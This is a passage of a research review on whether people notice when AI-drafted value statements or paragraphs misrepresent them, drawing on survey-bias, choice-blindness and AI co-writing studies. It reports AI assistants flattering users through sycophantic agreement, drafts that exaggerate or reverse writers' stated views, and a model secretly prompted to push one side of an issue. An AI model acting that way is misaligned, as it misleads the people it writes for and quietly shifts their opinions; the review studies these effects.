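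Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the assistants. It fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6 percent of those with the assistant that had no special instructions. However, the overall test for differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

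These results are more compatible with those of Chan and colleagues than they first appear. The witness chatbot agreed with details its own questions had planted, while Naveed and Fain's sycophantic assistants mostly agreed with views people already held. Agreement may simply strengthen whatever is being discussed. If so, in an interview about values, agreeing with a person's own answer would do little harm, while agreeing with an answer the model had suggested would do more. Neither experiment tested this with value statements.

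Participants' ratings are a poor way to tell whether an interviewer has influenced what they report. Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the one without special instructions. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), which shares its main title with Wuttke and colleagues' earlier study, rated an AI interviewer as clear and impartial. But people can only report influence they notice, and they have little reason to look for it when an interviewer agrees with them.

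## Why do people accept statements that do not fit them?

The participant in the published MGE interview approved a card that mentioned loyalty and blessing, although they had used neither word. Research on surveys, personality tests and moral opinions suggests several reasons why someone might do this. They may tend to agree with whatever is put to them, the statement may be so general that almost anyone would accept it, or they may not notice that it differs from what they said. Hardly any of this research used value statements, but each of these causes produces a different pattern of answers, and an organiser could look for the same patterns in approved cards.

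### A statement and its opposite

Researchers measure acquiescence by randomly dividing people into two groups, showing one group a statement and the other its opposite, and comparing the answers. If people answered only according to their opinions, the share who agreed with the statement would equal the share who disagreed with its opposite.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Some Americans read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and others read the reverse. Of those who read the first statement, 59.6 percent agreed, but of those who read the second, only 43.2 percent disagreed. A pollster could therefore have concluded either that most people blamed individuals or that most did not, depending on which version they used.

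Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts in six surveys in the United States and China. They randomly showed each person either the original statement or its negation. On all but one question, the original wording made the belief look more common. For example, 64 percent agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but when the statement said he had not, only 22 percent disagreed.

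One of the questions was about a political norm, which is closer to a value. Eighty percent agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, but 52 percent disagreed with the reversed statement that candidates "need not" accept it.

### Estimating how many people agree with anything

A simple model turns such results into an estimate. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and that everyone else answers truly. Among those who answer truly, a share *p* hold the view in the statement. Let *A* be the share of people who agree with the statement and *B* the share who agree with its opposite. Then:

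*A* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

*B* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

People who agree with anything count towards both *A* and *B*, while everyone else counts towards only one, depending on their view. Adding the two equations gives *A* + *B* = 1 + *a*, so *a* = *A* + *B* − 1.

Suppose that 70 percent of one group of parents agree that a child's understanding matters more than obedience, and 50 percent of a similar group agree that obedience matters more. Then *a* = 0.70 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.20, so a fifth of the parents agree with whichever statement they are shown. The other 80 percent answer truly. Subtracting the 20 percent from the 70 percent leaves 50 percent who truly favor understanding, so their share of those who answer truly is *p* = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, or 62.5 percent. The same calculation for the crime experiment gives *a* as about 0.16 and *p* as about 0.52, which is close to an even split.

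Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence slightly differently. They assume it raises agreement with both versions by the same amount, so the true level of belief is halfway between the two apparent levels. In the parenting example, 70 percent of one group support understanding and 50 percent of the other do (those who disagreed that obedience matters more), so the estimate would be 60 percent. The simple model gives a higher estimate because it excludes parents who agree with anything, whose real views are unknown.

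The simple model assumes that the two groups are alike and that the statements are true opposites. Random assignment ensures the first, but the second is harder to achieve. For example, someone could think both that candidates should accept a narrow defeat as a matter of decency and that nothing obliges them to. The model also assumes that nobody disagrees with everything. If some people do, *a* measures only how far the habitual agreers outnumber them.

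Another assumption is that everyone outside the share *a* answers without mistakes. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) cites an experiment in which people judging simple statements about numbers made errors on 2 percent of the affirmative statements and 35 percent of those containing "not". A test that reverses statements by adding "not" may therefore measure confusion as well as acquiescence.

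The term *a* does not describe a fixed group of people. In Hill and Roberts's research, the gap was 42 points for a question about the FBI director but small for one about whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. People who agreed with anything would have produced a similar gap on both questions.

Values cards are hard to test this way because most values have no opposite that anyone would defend. No parent would approve a card about discouraging discipline, for example. A fair reversal would have to reverse a priority, such as understanding over obedience, but MGE cards do not state priorities. Even if they did, the calculation would estimate only how common acquiescence was in a group, not whether one father's "yes" was sincere.

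### Politeness, low effort and mixed feelings

Researchers disagree about why acquiescence happens. As Saris and colleagues explain, some people may agree because they are polite by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others may assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone they see as having higher status. Krosnick's theory, satisficing, is that many respondents save effort by settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. People who check a claim tend to look first for reasons it is true, so someone who stops early will usually have found only reasons to agree.

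Acquiescence also appears in online surveys, which have no interviewer, so politeness towards an interviewer cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence for low effort is better. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2025) repeated part of Hill and Roberts's experiment on the same survey platform and on a panel with more careful respondents. The average gap between the two versions of a question was about 12 percentage points on the original platform and 5 on the more careful panel.

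Hill and Roberts first reported more acquiescence among less educated people. The researchers who later ran the repeat told them that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105. After Hill and Roberts corrected the error, the most educated respondents seemed to acquiesce most. The repeat found no link with education on the better panel, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes the earlier pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Carelessness may not explain everything, however, because Hill and Roberts found similar gaps on factual questions when they paid people for correct answers.

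Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that agreement with opposite statements often reflects real ambivalence, whereas the explanations above treat it as a kind of error. In their account, most people have no ready-made opinion on most political issues. They have a mix of reasons for favouring one side or the other, and they answer according to whichever reasons come to mind. The wording of a question and the questions before it influence which reasons people think of.

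Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent among people who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, presumably because that question made them think about fairness. Zaller and Feldman also show that only about half of the people in a 1980 survey gave the same answer to a political question six months later, though about 30 percent would have done so by chance.

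Ambivalence is a poor explanation for the result about the FBI director, since few people have mixed feelings about whether an official told Congress something. It is a much more plausible explanation when the statements are about values. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed a man who thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth but was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. He could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, and he would have had a sincere reason to agree with a statement on either side.

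A father who approves the "Inspiring Discipline" card may be in the same position. He may care about his son's sense of achievement when a card reminds him of it, and about obedience when the boy refuses to sit down. If so, his approval is honest, but he might have approved a card about obedience just as readily.

### When an interviewer offers an answer

Acquiescence in a questionnaire usually means ticking "agree". It can also occur in interviews, although the chance to explain oneself might be expected to reduce it. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a situation much like a model offering a paraphrase and asking whether it is right.

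Survey designers often test draft questions by asking people how they understood them. Conrad and colleagues tested a health questionnaire for Latino Americans this way and analysed 67 interviews. In 41 of them, the interviewer suggested an unlikely interpretation of each question and asked whether the person had thought of it that way. For example, after a draft question about how important it is that people are judged by their own actions rather than their families' actions, the interviewer asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the other 26 interviews, people were free to say whom they had pictured doing the judging.

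People accepted the suggested interpretation, fully or partly, 45.2 percent of the time. Those who got the open question came up with it themselves 22.8 percent of the time, and gave it as their only interpretation 9.6 percent of the time. So in about half of the cases where people accepted the interpretation, they probably would not have come up with it themselves. The people who accepted it were describing what they had just been thinking, and nobody else could contradict them about that. The same is true of people asked what they value.

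The pattern again fits low effort better than politeness. People without a bachelor's degree accepted 53 percent of the suggestions, compared with 31 percent for people with one, while answers to the open questions differed little by education. The researchers had expected Latino participants to accept more suggestions, because some earlier work links their acquiescence to a cultural norm of being agreeable. They did not find this, but they had only ten non-Latino participants for comparison.

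People can be drawn to an answer because it is offered, even when the question does not call for a yes or no. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment on work values, which are closer to value statements than the subjects of most of this research. In it, Schuman and Presser asked some people what they would most prefer in a job and asked others to choose from a list of five things.

| What people most preferred in a job | Chose it from the list | Gave a similar answer unprompted |
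|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |

Nearly 60 percent of the answers people gave without seeing the list did not match anything on it. Many people wanted pleasant work or good conditions, which were not on the list. Schuman and Presser then wrote a new list based on the unprompted answers, but it still covered only 58 percent of what people said when they had no list.

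A researcher who saw only the first list would have concluded that most people put accomplishment first. This looks like an endorsement effect, but the unprompted answers are not necessarily more accurate, because a person may care about accomplishment and not think of it when a stranger asks. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that answers to a well-designed list are sometimes more valid. A statement written without help can also leave out something important, so a difference between it and a card does not by itself show that the card is wrong.

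### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also approve a statement because it would suit nearly everybody. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer warned that a personality description may have "universal validity", and compared such a description to the observation that an animal has two eyes. That is true of every vertebrate, so it does not distinguish one from another.

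Forer gave a personality test to 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received what looked like an individual result, but they all got the same text, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One line was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." According to Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, the students rated the description's accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Only five students rated it below 4, and none rated it below 2. Psychologists call this tendency to accept generic descriptions as accurate the Forer or Barnum effect.

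The students may have been right that the statements fit them, since most people do want others to like them. Their mistake was to take the fit as evidence that the test had worked. People could make the same mistake with a value statement. A card on which ChatGPT helps parents to raise responsible children could fit almost every parent who approved it and still show nothing about how they differ.

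People find a text more convincing when they believe it is personal. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a thesis on why people believe what AI tells them about themselves, notes that people rate a description more favourably when they think it was written for them, even if the content is identical. In the thesis's own experiments, 238 people received invented predictions about their behaviour and found positive predictions more valid and more personal than negative ones. A drafted value statement seems personal because it follows a long personal conversation, and it is nearly always flattering because it describes what someone cherishes.

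No published study seems to have repeated Forer's experiment with value statements written by a language model. The nearest evidence, from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), concerns opinions. People wrote a paragraph giving their view and also edited an AI version of it, and they preferred the AI version in 63.0 percent of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they explained that it reflected their opinion better than their own text had. They may have been right, since many people have trouble putting a view into words. But they could also have preferred the AI version because its wording was smoother or more general, and we can't tell which from their explanations alone.

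### Does a specific list protect against this?

MGE's designers want the cards to list specific criteria instead of slogans, which ought to help. A father who would accept "discipline" without thinking might hesitate over a list of role models, strategies and achievements. But a list can be detailed and still fit most people. Most parents who want their children to do homework would probably like all four items on the "Inspiring Discipline" card. An item such as "whether he can tell his grandfather honestly how school is going" would fit far fewer of them, and a parent it didn't fit would easily notice.

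How much a list helps also depends on how people read it. A longer list protects people who check every item, but it makes approval easier for those who approve as soon as one item fits. Consider a card with four items, each of which suits 80 percent of parents, independently of the others. If parents reject the card when any item is wrong, about 41 percent will approve it (0.8⁴). If they instead approve it when at least one item fits, about 94 percent will approve it even when each item suits only half of them (1 − 0.5⁴).

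The Meaning Alignment Institute also wants cards with broad appeal, which works against very personal items. The item about the grandfather would make a card more faithful to one father but useless to almost everyone else. A good shared card therefore has some of the universal validity that Forer warned about. Whether that is a fault depends on what the organisers claim the card shows. It can show that many people accept a value, but it is weak evidence that the interview found what any one of them cares about most.

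### Failing to notice a swapped answer

The Barnum effect depends on vague text, but people can also accept a precise statement that contradicts what they have just said. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden first demonstrated this with photographs. People chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and many explained why they had chosen the face they were handed. The researchers called this choice blindness.

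Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, then tried it with moral opinions, which are much closer to value statements. They asked 160 volunteers to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements in a two-page survey, some about general moral principles and others about issues in the news. When the volunteers turned the page, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper and exposed new wording for two of the statements. The volunteers' ratings stayed in place, next to statements that now meant the opposite. Corbyn, in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, gives the example of a statement that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden, where the new wording replaced "forbidden" with "permitted".

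The researchers then asked the volunteers to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. The volunteers missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions did better, but even when they had chosen the most extreme rating on the scale, they missed the reversal about a third of the time.

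*Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* reports that many people still miss such swaps when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account. So the volunteers' acceptance of the changed statements is probably not fully explained by embarrassment about mentioning the change, or by misreading a long sentence in which one word was different. The paper lists similar results for consumer choices, political preferences and people's reports of their own psychiatric symptoms.

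Embarrassment is also a poor explanation for lasting changes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of participants' answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations, and when they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same result. People who scored higher on analytical skill corrected more of the alterations, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

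Participants who had also given reasons for the altered answers changed their attitudes considerably more than those who had only confirmed them. If someone in an interview about values doesn't notice that a draft is wrong, explaining why it fits them could likewise make the error last, turning an endorsement effect into a suggestion effect. This could happen even though asking for an explanation seems like a good way to check a draft.

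Hall writes in *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*, a proposal for a large online study, that such results have created considerable problems for current models of attitudes. They are less of a problem for Zaller and Feldman's account, because someone who already has considerations on both sides can defend either answer without inventing anything, particularly when their own rating seems to show which side they took.

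*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with the kind of text that people judge when they help train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of responses and wrote down why they preferred one. On some trials, the researchers presented the response that the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. These participants were judging someone else's text, whereas people may read a values card more carefully because it is about them.

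A reversed answer, though, ought to be easier to notice than most errors on a card. The model may drop a condition, add a motive or replace "the Bible" with "religious beliefs", and the card will still sound like the participant. MGE's software can also replace a new card with one from an earlier participant. Nobody intends to deceive the new participant, but they still have to rely on memory to notice any difference.

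### What each cause predicts for a drafted value statement

Suppose the father has said his son should do his homework because a family depends on everyone keeping their word. Each cause would lead him to approve a different kind of wrong draft.

| Cause | Wrong draft he would approve | Draft he would probably reject |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | One that puts obedience before understanding, and also one that puts understanding before obedience | Few, whatever they contain |
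| Barnum effect | A general, favourable card written for another parent | A narrow or unflattering card written for another parent |
| Choice blindness | A specific card close to his own words, with "keeping their word" changed to "doing as they are told" | A card on a subject he never mentioned |

A father who agrees with everything will also approve the general card, so we cannot tell why he approved it from that card alone. He would also have to see a narrow card written for someone else. Researchers can use such foils to measure how often people approve drafts that are not theirs.

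Someone who agrees with two statements that express opposite priorities may be ambivalent, or may just be saying yes. Asking them to choose between the statements and describe a time when the choice mattered could help distinguish the two. Someone who cares about both priorities should be able to explain what draws them to each, while someone who was just saying yes would have less to say.

In the published MGE interview, the participant's two objections are evidence against acquiescence. "Loyalty" and "blessing" are broad, favourable words that most religious people would accept, so the Barnum effect is a better explanation. But the participant may have failed to notice that the words were new. The interviewer could have checked by asking which parts of the card the participant remembered saying. If the participant had claimed "loyalty" as their own word, they would have mistaken the model's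 wording for theirs. If they had recognised it as new and still wanted to keep it, the interviewer could have asked what loyalty had meant in a decision they had made.

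## How often do people correct text that AI writes in their name?

In MGE, an unfaithful card gets fixed only if the participant notices the problem and bothers to correct it. In the closest experiment to this step, which concerned political opinions rather than value statements, people left about three quarters of the AI's drafts unchanged.

### Writing first, then judging a draft

The experiment is the first of five studies in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg, Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield. They gave 1,501 UK adults three political propositions each, for example that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons in bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least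 100 words.

Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph using only the rating, only the bullet points or only the writer's paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

Participants edited the AI's text in only 23 percent of cases, and most edits were small. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the median edited paragraph scored 0.96 against the AI's original. Participants preferred the AI's version in 63.0 percent of cases, preferred their own in 15.7 percent, and had no preference in the rest. In 52.1 percent of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they did so because it reflected their opinion better.

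These figures are more informative than an ordinary approval rate because the writers had already written their own paragraphs, so accepting the AI's saved them no work. They had also just worked out their reasons and could compare the AI's words with their own. An MGE participant usually has no text except the card, and has to do more work if they don't approve it.

Low effort may still explain why some drafts went unedited, since a writer who planned to choose their own paragraph had little reason to fix the AI's. But writers preferred their own version in only 15.7 percent of cases, so this can explain only a small part of the unedited drafts.

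### What strangers saw in the approved paragraphs

Röttger and colleagues tested how the AI changed the impression a writer made by having 10,017 other people read both kinds of paragraph without knowing how each was written. Each reader judged ten paragraphs on 29 questions about the quality of the writing and the writer's opinion, personality, emotions and background. The main analysis left out cases where the writer had preferred their own version.

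When people wrote with AI assistance, readers thought they were more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points) than when the same people wrote without it. Readers also found their paragraphs more informative (by 23.4 points) and thought the writers were more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer.

The AI also made the writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unsure (10th percentile for confidence) seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6 points. Part of this difference may be chance, because some paragraphs get unusually low ratings by bad luck, and any second version would be rated higher. But the overall spread of confidence ratings also narrowed, which this kind of chance would not cause. The AI therefore misrepresented hesitant people the most. If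 one model drafts for everyone, this could also affect a group's collective result.

The size of the changes depended on what the AI had to work with.

| What the AI received | Average change in readers' ratings, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The writer's rating alone | 10.5 |
| The writer's bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| The writer's paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

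Bullet points were hardly better than a number alone, even though they contained the writer's reasons. A model drafting a values card works from a chat, which usually contains more than a few bullet points but is rarely a finished statement in the person's own words.

Models can change the meaning of a text even when a person has already finished writing it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback, and in one condition asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". The corrected version dropped "perhaps" and stated that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. It also added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the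 cars efficiently.

Röttger and colleagues' last two studies tested whether such changes affect what readers do. In one, 802 readers received 20 pence for each paragraph and decided how much of it to send to the writer. The writer would supposedly get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human ones did.

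Both effects came mostly from paragraphs in which the AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made. In those paragraphs, the advantage was 2.49 pence in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Where the AI had changed that impression little, the trust advantage fell to 0.58 pence and there was no significant advantage in persuasion. MGE participants vote on model-written cards, so the same qualities could influence which values they judge wiser.

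### Unwelcome in principle, approved in practice

The writers welcomed some of these changes. When Röttger and colleagues asked them how acceptable various effects of AI assistance would be, they gave making their writing clearer an average rating of 80.8 out of 100. They gave making their political opinions seem more extreme an average of only 35.0, yet they had approved paragraphs that did this.

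Perhaps they did not know that AI has this effect. In the second study, 669 new writers did the same task, and most had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing. Some warnings described unwelcome effects, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme, while others described welcome effects or both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's version or preferred it. Without a warning, people edited it 23.1 percent of the time and preferred it 57.8 percent of the time.

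Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the writers' preference. That conclusion may be too strong, because a writer could believe a general warning that AI exaggerates and still not notice the sentence that overstates their own view. Each warning also went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

The third study, with 769 writers, tested a way to improve the drafts themselves. This time the AI worked only from bullet points. Its drafts with the ordinary prompt made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. When 113 words were added to the prompt to explain the problem and tell the model to preserve the writer's stance, the distortion was 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

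The other remedy had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and then chose among them. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the first study to train two reward models, which are models that predict human judgments. One predicted where readers would place a candidate between 0 (strongly against the proposition) and 100 (strongly for it). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. If *s* is the candidate's predicted position and *t* is the writer's, the difference in extremity is:

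*δ* = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|

Suppose the writer's predicted position is 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate paragraph at 85 is 35 points from the middle, so *δ* = 15 and the candidate is too extreme. A candidate at 66 is slightly too mild, with *δ* = −4. The system multiplied the size of *δ* by 0.688 for candidates that were too extreme and by 0.448 for those that were too mild, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than too mild. It then picked the candidate with the lowest result, here the one at 66.

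The formula measures only distance from the middle, so a candidate at 30, on the other side of the issue, would count as a perfect match. A model that has the writer's reasons is unlikely to produce such a candidate, but the system checked only how strong the opinion sounded, not which side it was on.

This method reduced the distortion by 54.6 percent, to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The selected paragraphs also gained less in clarity and apparent confidence than the ordinary drafts, and writers liked those gains. An organiser who chose between the two systems by writers' approval alone would have picked the one that exaggerated their opinions more.

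### Better words for the same opinion?

A more favourable reading of these results is that the AI's paragraphs expressed what the writers had meant all along, and readers formed a different impression only because the writers' own paragraphs had represented them poorly.

Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, found some support for this in software design. They asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new programming tool, then had GPT-4o revise them. The participants typically rated the revisions as closer to their intent than the originals. For 43 percent of the 130 revisions, they said the model had added something important that they had not mentioned, and for 35 percent they said it had helped them understand their own requirement.

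Participants reported errors in only seven revisions, but six of those seven reports came from the ten most experienced participants. The model may have done worse with experienced people's requirements, or less experienced participants may not have known enough to spot its mistakes. It is unclear which group an MGE participant resembles. People know their own lives better than anyone else does, but few have tried to write down what they attend to when they choose.

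One result from Röttger and colleagues counts against better wording as the whole explanation. Writers answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, such as how confident they were in their opinion. Readers' impressions matched the writers' own answers less well when the writers had used AI. If the AI had mainly helped people express what they really thought, the match should have improved.

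Some writers may have knowingly chosen a clear paragraph that slightly overstated their view over a clumsy one that got its strength right. They needed a paragraph to explain their opinion to someone, and the clear one may have done that better. The drop in preference for the less extreme drafts fits this explanation. The same choice would be harder to justify for a value statement that organisers use to train an AI system, because the exaggeration would become part of the data.

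The experiment may also overstate how readily people approve statements of their values. Röttger and colleagues assigned the topics, the median writer rated an issue's importance at 65 out of 100, and the paragraphs had no consequences for the writers. The main results still held when the researchers excluded issues that writers cared or knew little about. The three AI models dated from mid-2025, and a newer one might more closely follow the instruction to preserve a writer's stance.

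### When mistakes have consequences

People can miss errors in AI drafts even when those errors could hurt someone. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Ninety percent of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

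The faulty drafts tested how carefully the physicians read, since the researchers knew which ones a careful reader should reject. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of these drafts unedited. They must therefore have edited some of the others without fixing the error, so an edit does not prove that someone checked the whole text.

In real clinics, people seem to edit more. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 UK general practitioners who used AI to write up consultations. 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the notes, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

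But people who are responsible for the result do not always edit heavily. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) measured how much of an AI's draft remained in 108 reports by analysts at a security operations centre, which watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The median report kept 96.7 percent of the draft. The analysts used 35 drafts word for word and wrote ten reports from scratch. When they used part of a draft, they most often removed the recommended action and left the analysis unchanged.

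An editing rate alone does not show whether the drafts were good or the readers were careless, and polished prose makes this harder to judge. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), academics who did not know the source of an abstract judged AI-written ones closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less. Values cards are also usually fluent, regardless of how good the interview was.

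### Feeling that a text is one's own

Someone can approve a text without feeling that it is theirs. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people felt little ownership of a message written entirely by AI but still did not name the AI as its author. *Owning what one did not make* therefore distinguishes feeling that a text is "mine" from feeling that one produced it and from being responsible for it. Earlier research cited in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that people feel less ownership of a text when they write less of it.

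An organiser who asks people only whether they are satisfied with an AI-written text can miss that it sounds less like them. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write much of the essay. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with them.

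The share of essays that took a neutral position was also 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. This result seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI made writers sound more extreme, but the models received different information. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, whereas participants in the essay experiment could give the model the question alone. Models may exaggerate a position they are given and avoid taking a side when they are given none.

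Editing a draft can restore the feeling of ownership without removing much of the model's influence. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants wrote some texts alone and edited AI drafts of others for at least two minutes each. Using software that compares writing styles, the researchers found that editing brought the drafts closer to people's own writing, but the edited texts still resembled AI writing far more than their own. The participants nonetheless considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone.

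The software measured style and not content, and it compared texts written for different tasks, which may have made the edited ones look less personal than they were. But other studies support the same conclusion. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) relied heavily on AI drafts and often made only small edits, yet reported a sense of control and authorship. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had written with AI suggestions and found that they felt in full control because they could, in principle, always edit the text. The option to edit may give people this feeling whether or not they use it.

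### Remembering who wrote what

A person who approves a card may later remember its contents as their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember what came from AI, using practical problems such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. 184 people produced 40 short ideas and wrote a sentence about each. They got half of the ideas from a chatbot and used it for half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether they had produced each idea and sentence alone or with AI support.

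| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying whose idea it was when the chatbot had come up with it but they had written it up themselves. They were right only 37.7 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They probably remembered writing the sentence and assumed that the idea was theirs too. Their average confidence in these answers was still 80 out of 100, about the same as for the other ideas that involved the chatbot.

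The same thing could happen in an interview about values. If the model mentions a sense of achievement and the father then explains in his own words why it matters to his son, he may later be sure he raised it himself. He would probably remember his own values better than one of 40 ideas about plastic waste, though. His answer would also be more reliable if the interviewer asked him straight away rather than a week later.

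Zindulka and colleagues also included sentences that the participants had never seen. When these sentences were about a problem the participants had worked on, the participants claimed to remember working on 39 percent of the sentences. Someone who looks at a card a week after the interview could therefore sincerely believe it is their own even if the software had substituted another participant's.

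## Does writing with an opinionated model change what people think?

Writing with an opinionated model does change what people think, although the measured changes are modest and nobody knows how long they last. In three large experiments, people wrote a short text with a model set up to make suggestions favouring one side of an issue. Their opinions ended up closer to that side than those of people who wrote alone. These experiments concerned public issues such as social media and the death penalty, not value statements. A smaller experiment measured people's values after they chatted with a model instructed not to take sides. Their values also shifted, but the shift had largely disappeared by the next task.

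### An assistant with a view on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation, which appeared letter by letter after their text. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

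The researchers had secretly told the assistant to argue that social media is good for society when it worked with about half of these people, and that it is bad when it worked with the rest. An instruction placed before the text was not enough, because the model followed writers who argued strongly for the other side. So the researchers inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Even then, the writer's words limited the slant. The model took the intended side in 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested, but in only 62 percent of the sentences it finished for the writer.

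Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28 percent of their sentences and bad in 38 percent. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Laziness explains only part of this. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote texts that leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.38 points on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. The slower writers still leaned its way even though they had ample time to write five sentences. People also wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. About one person in four accepted no suggestions.

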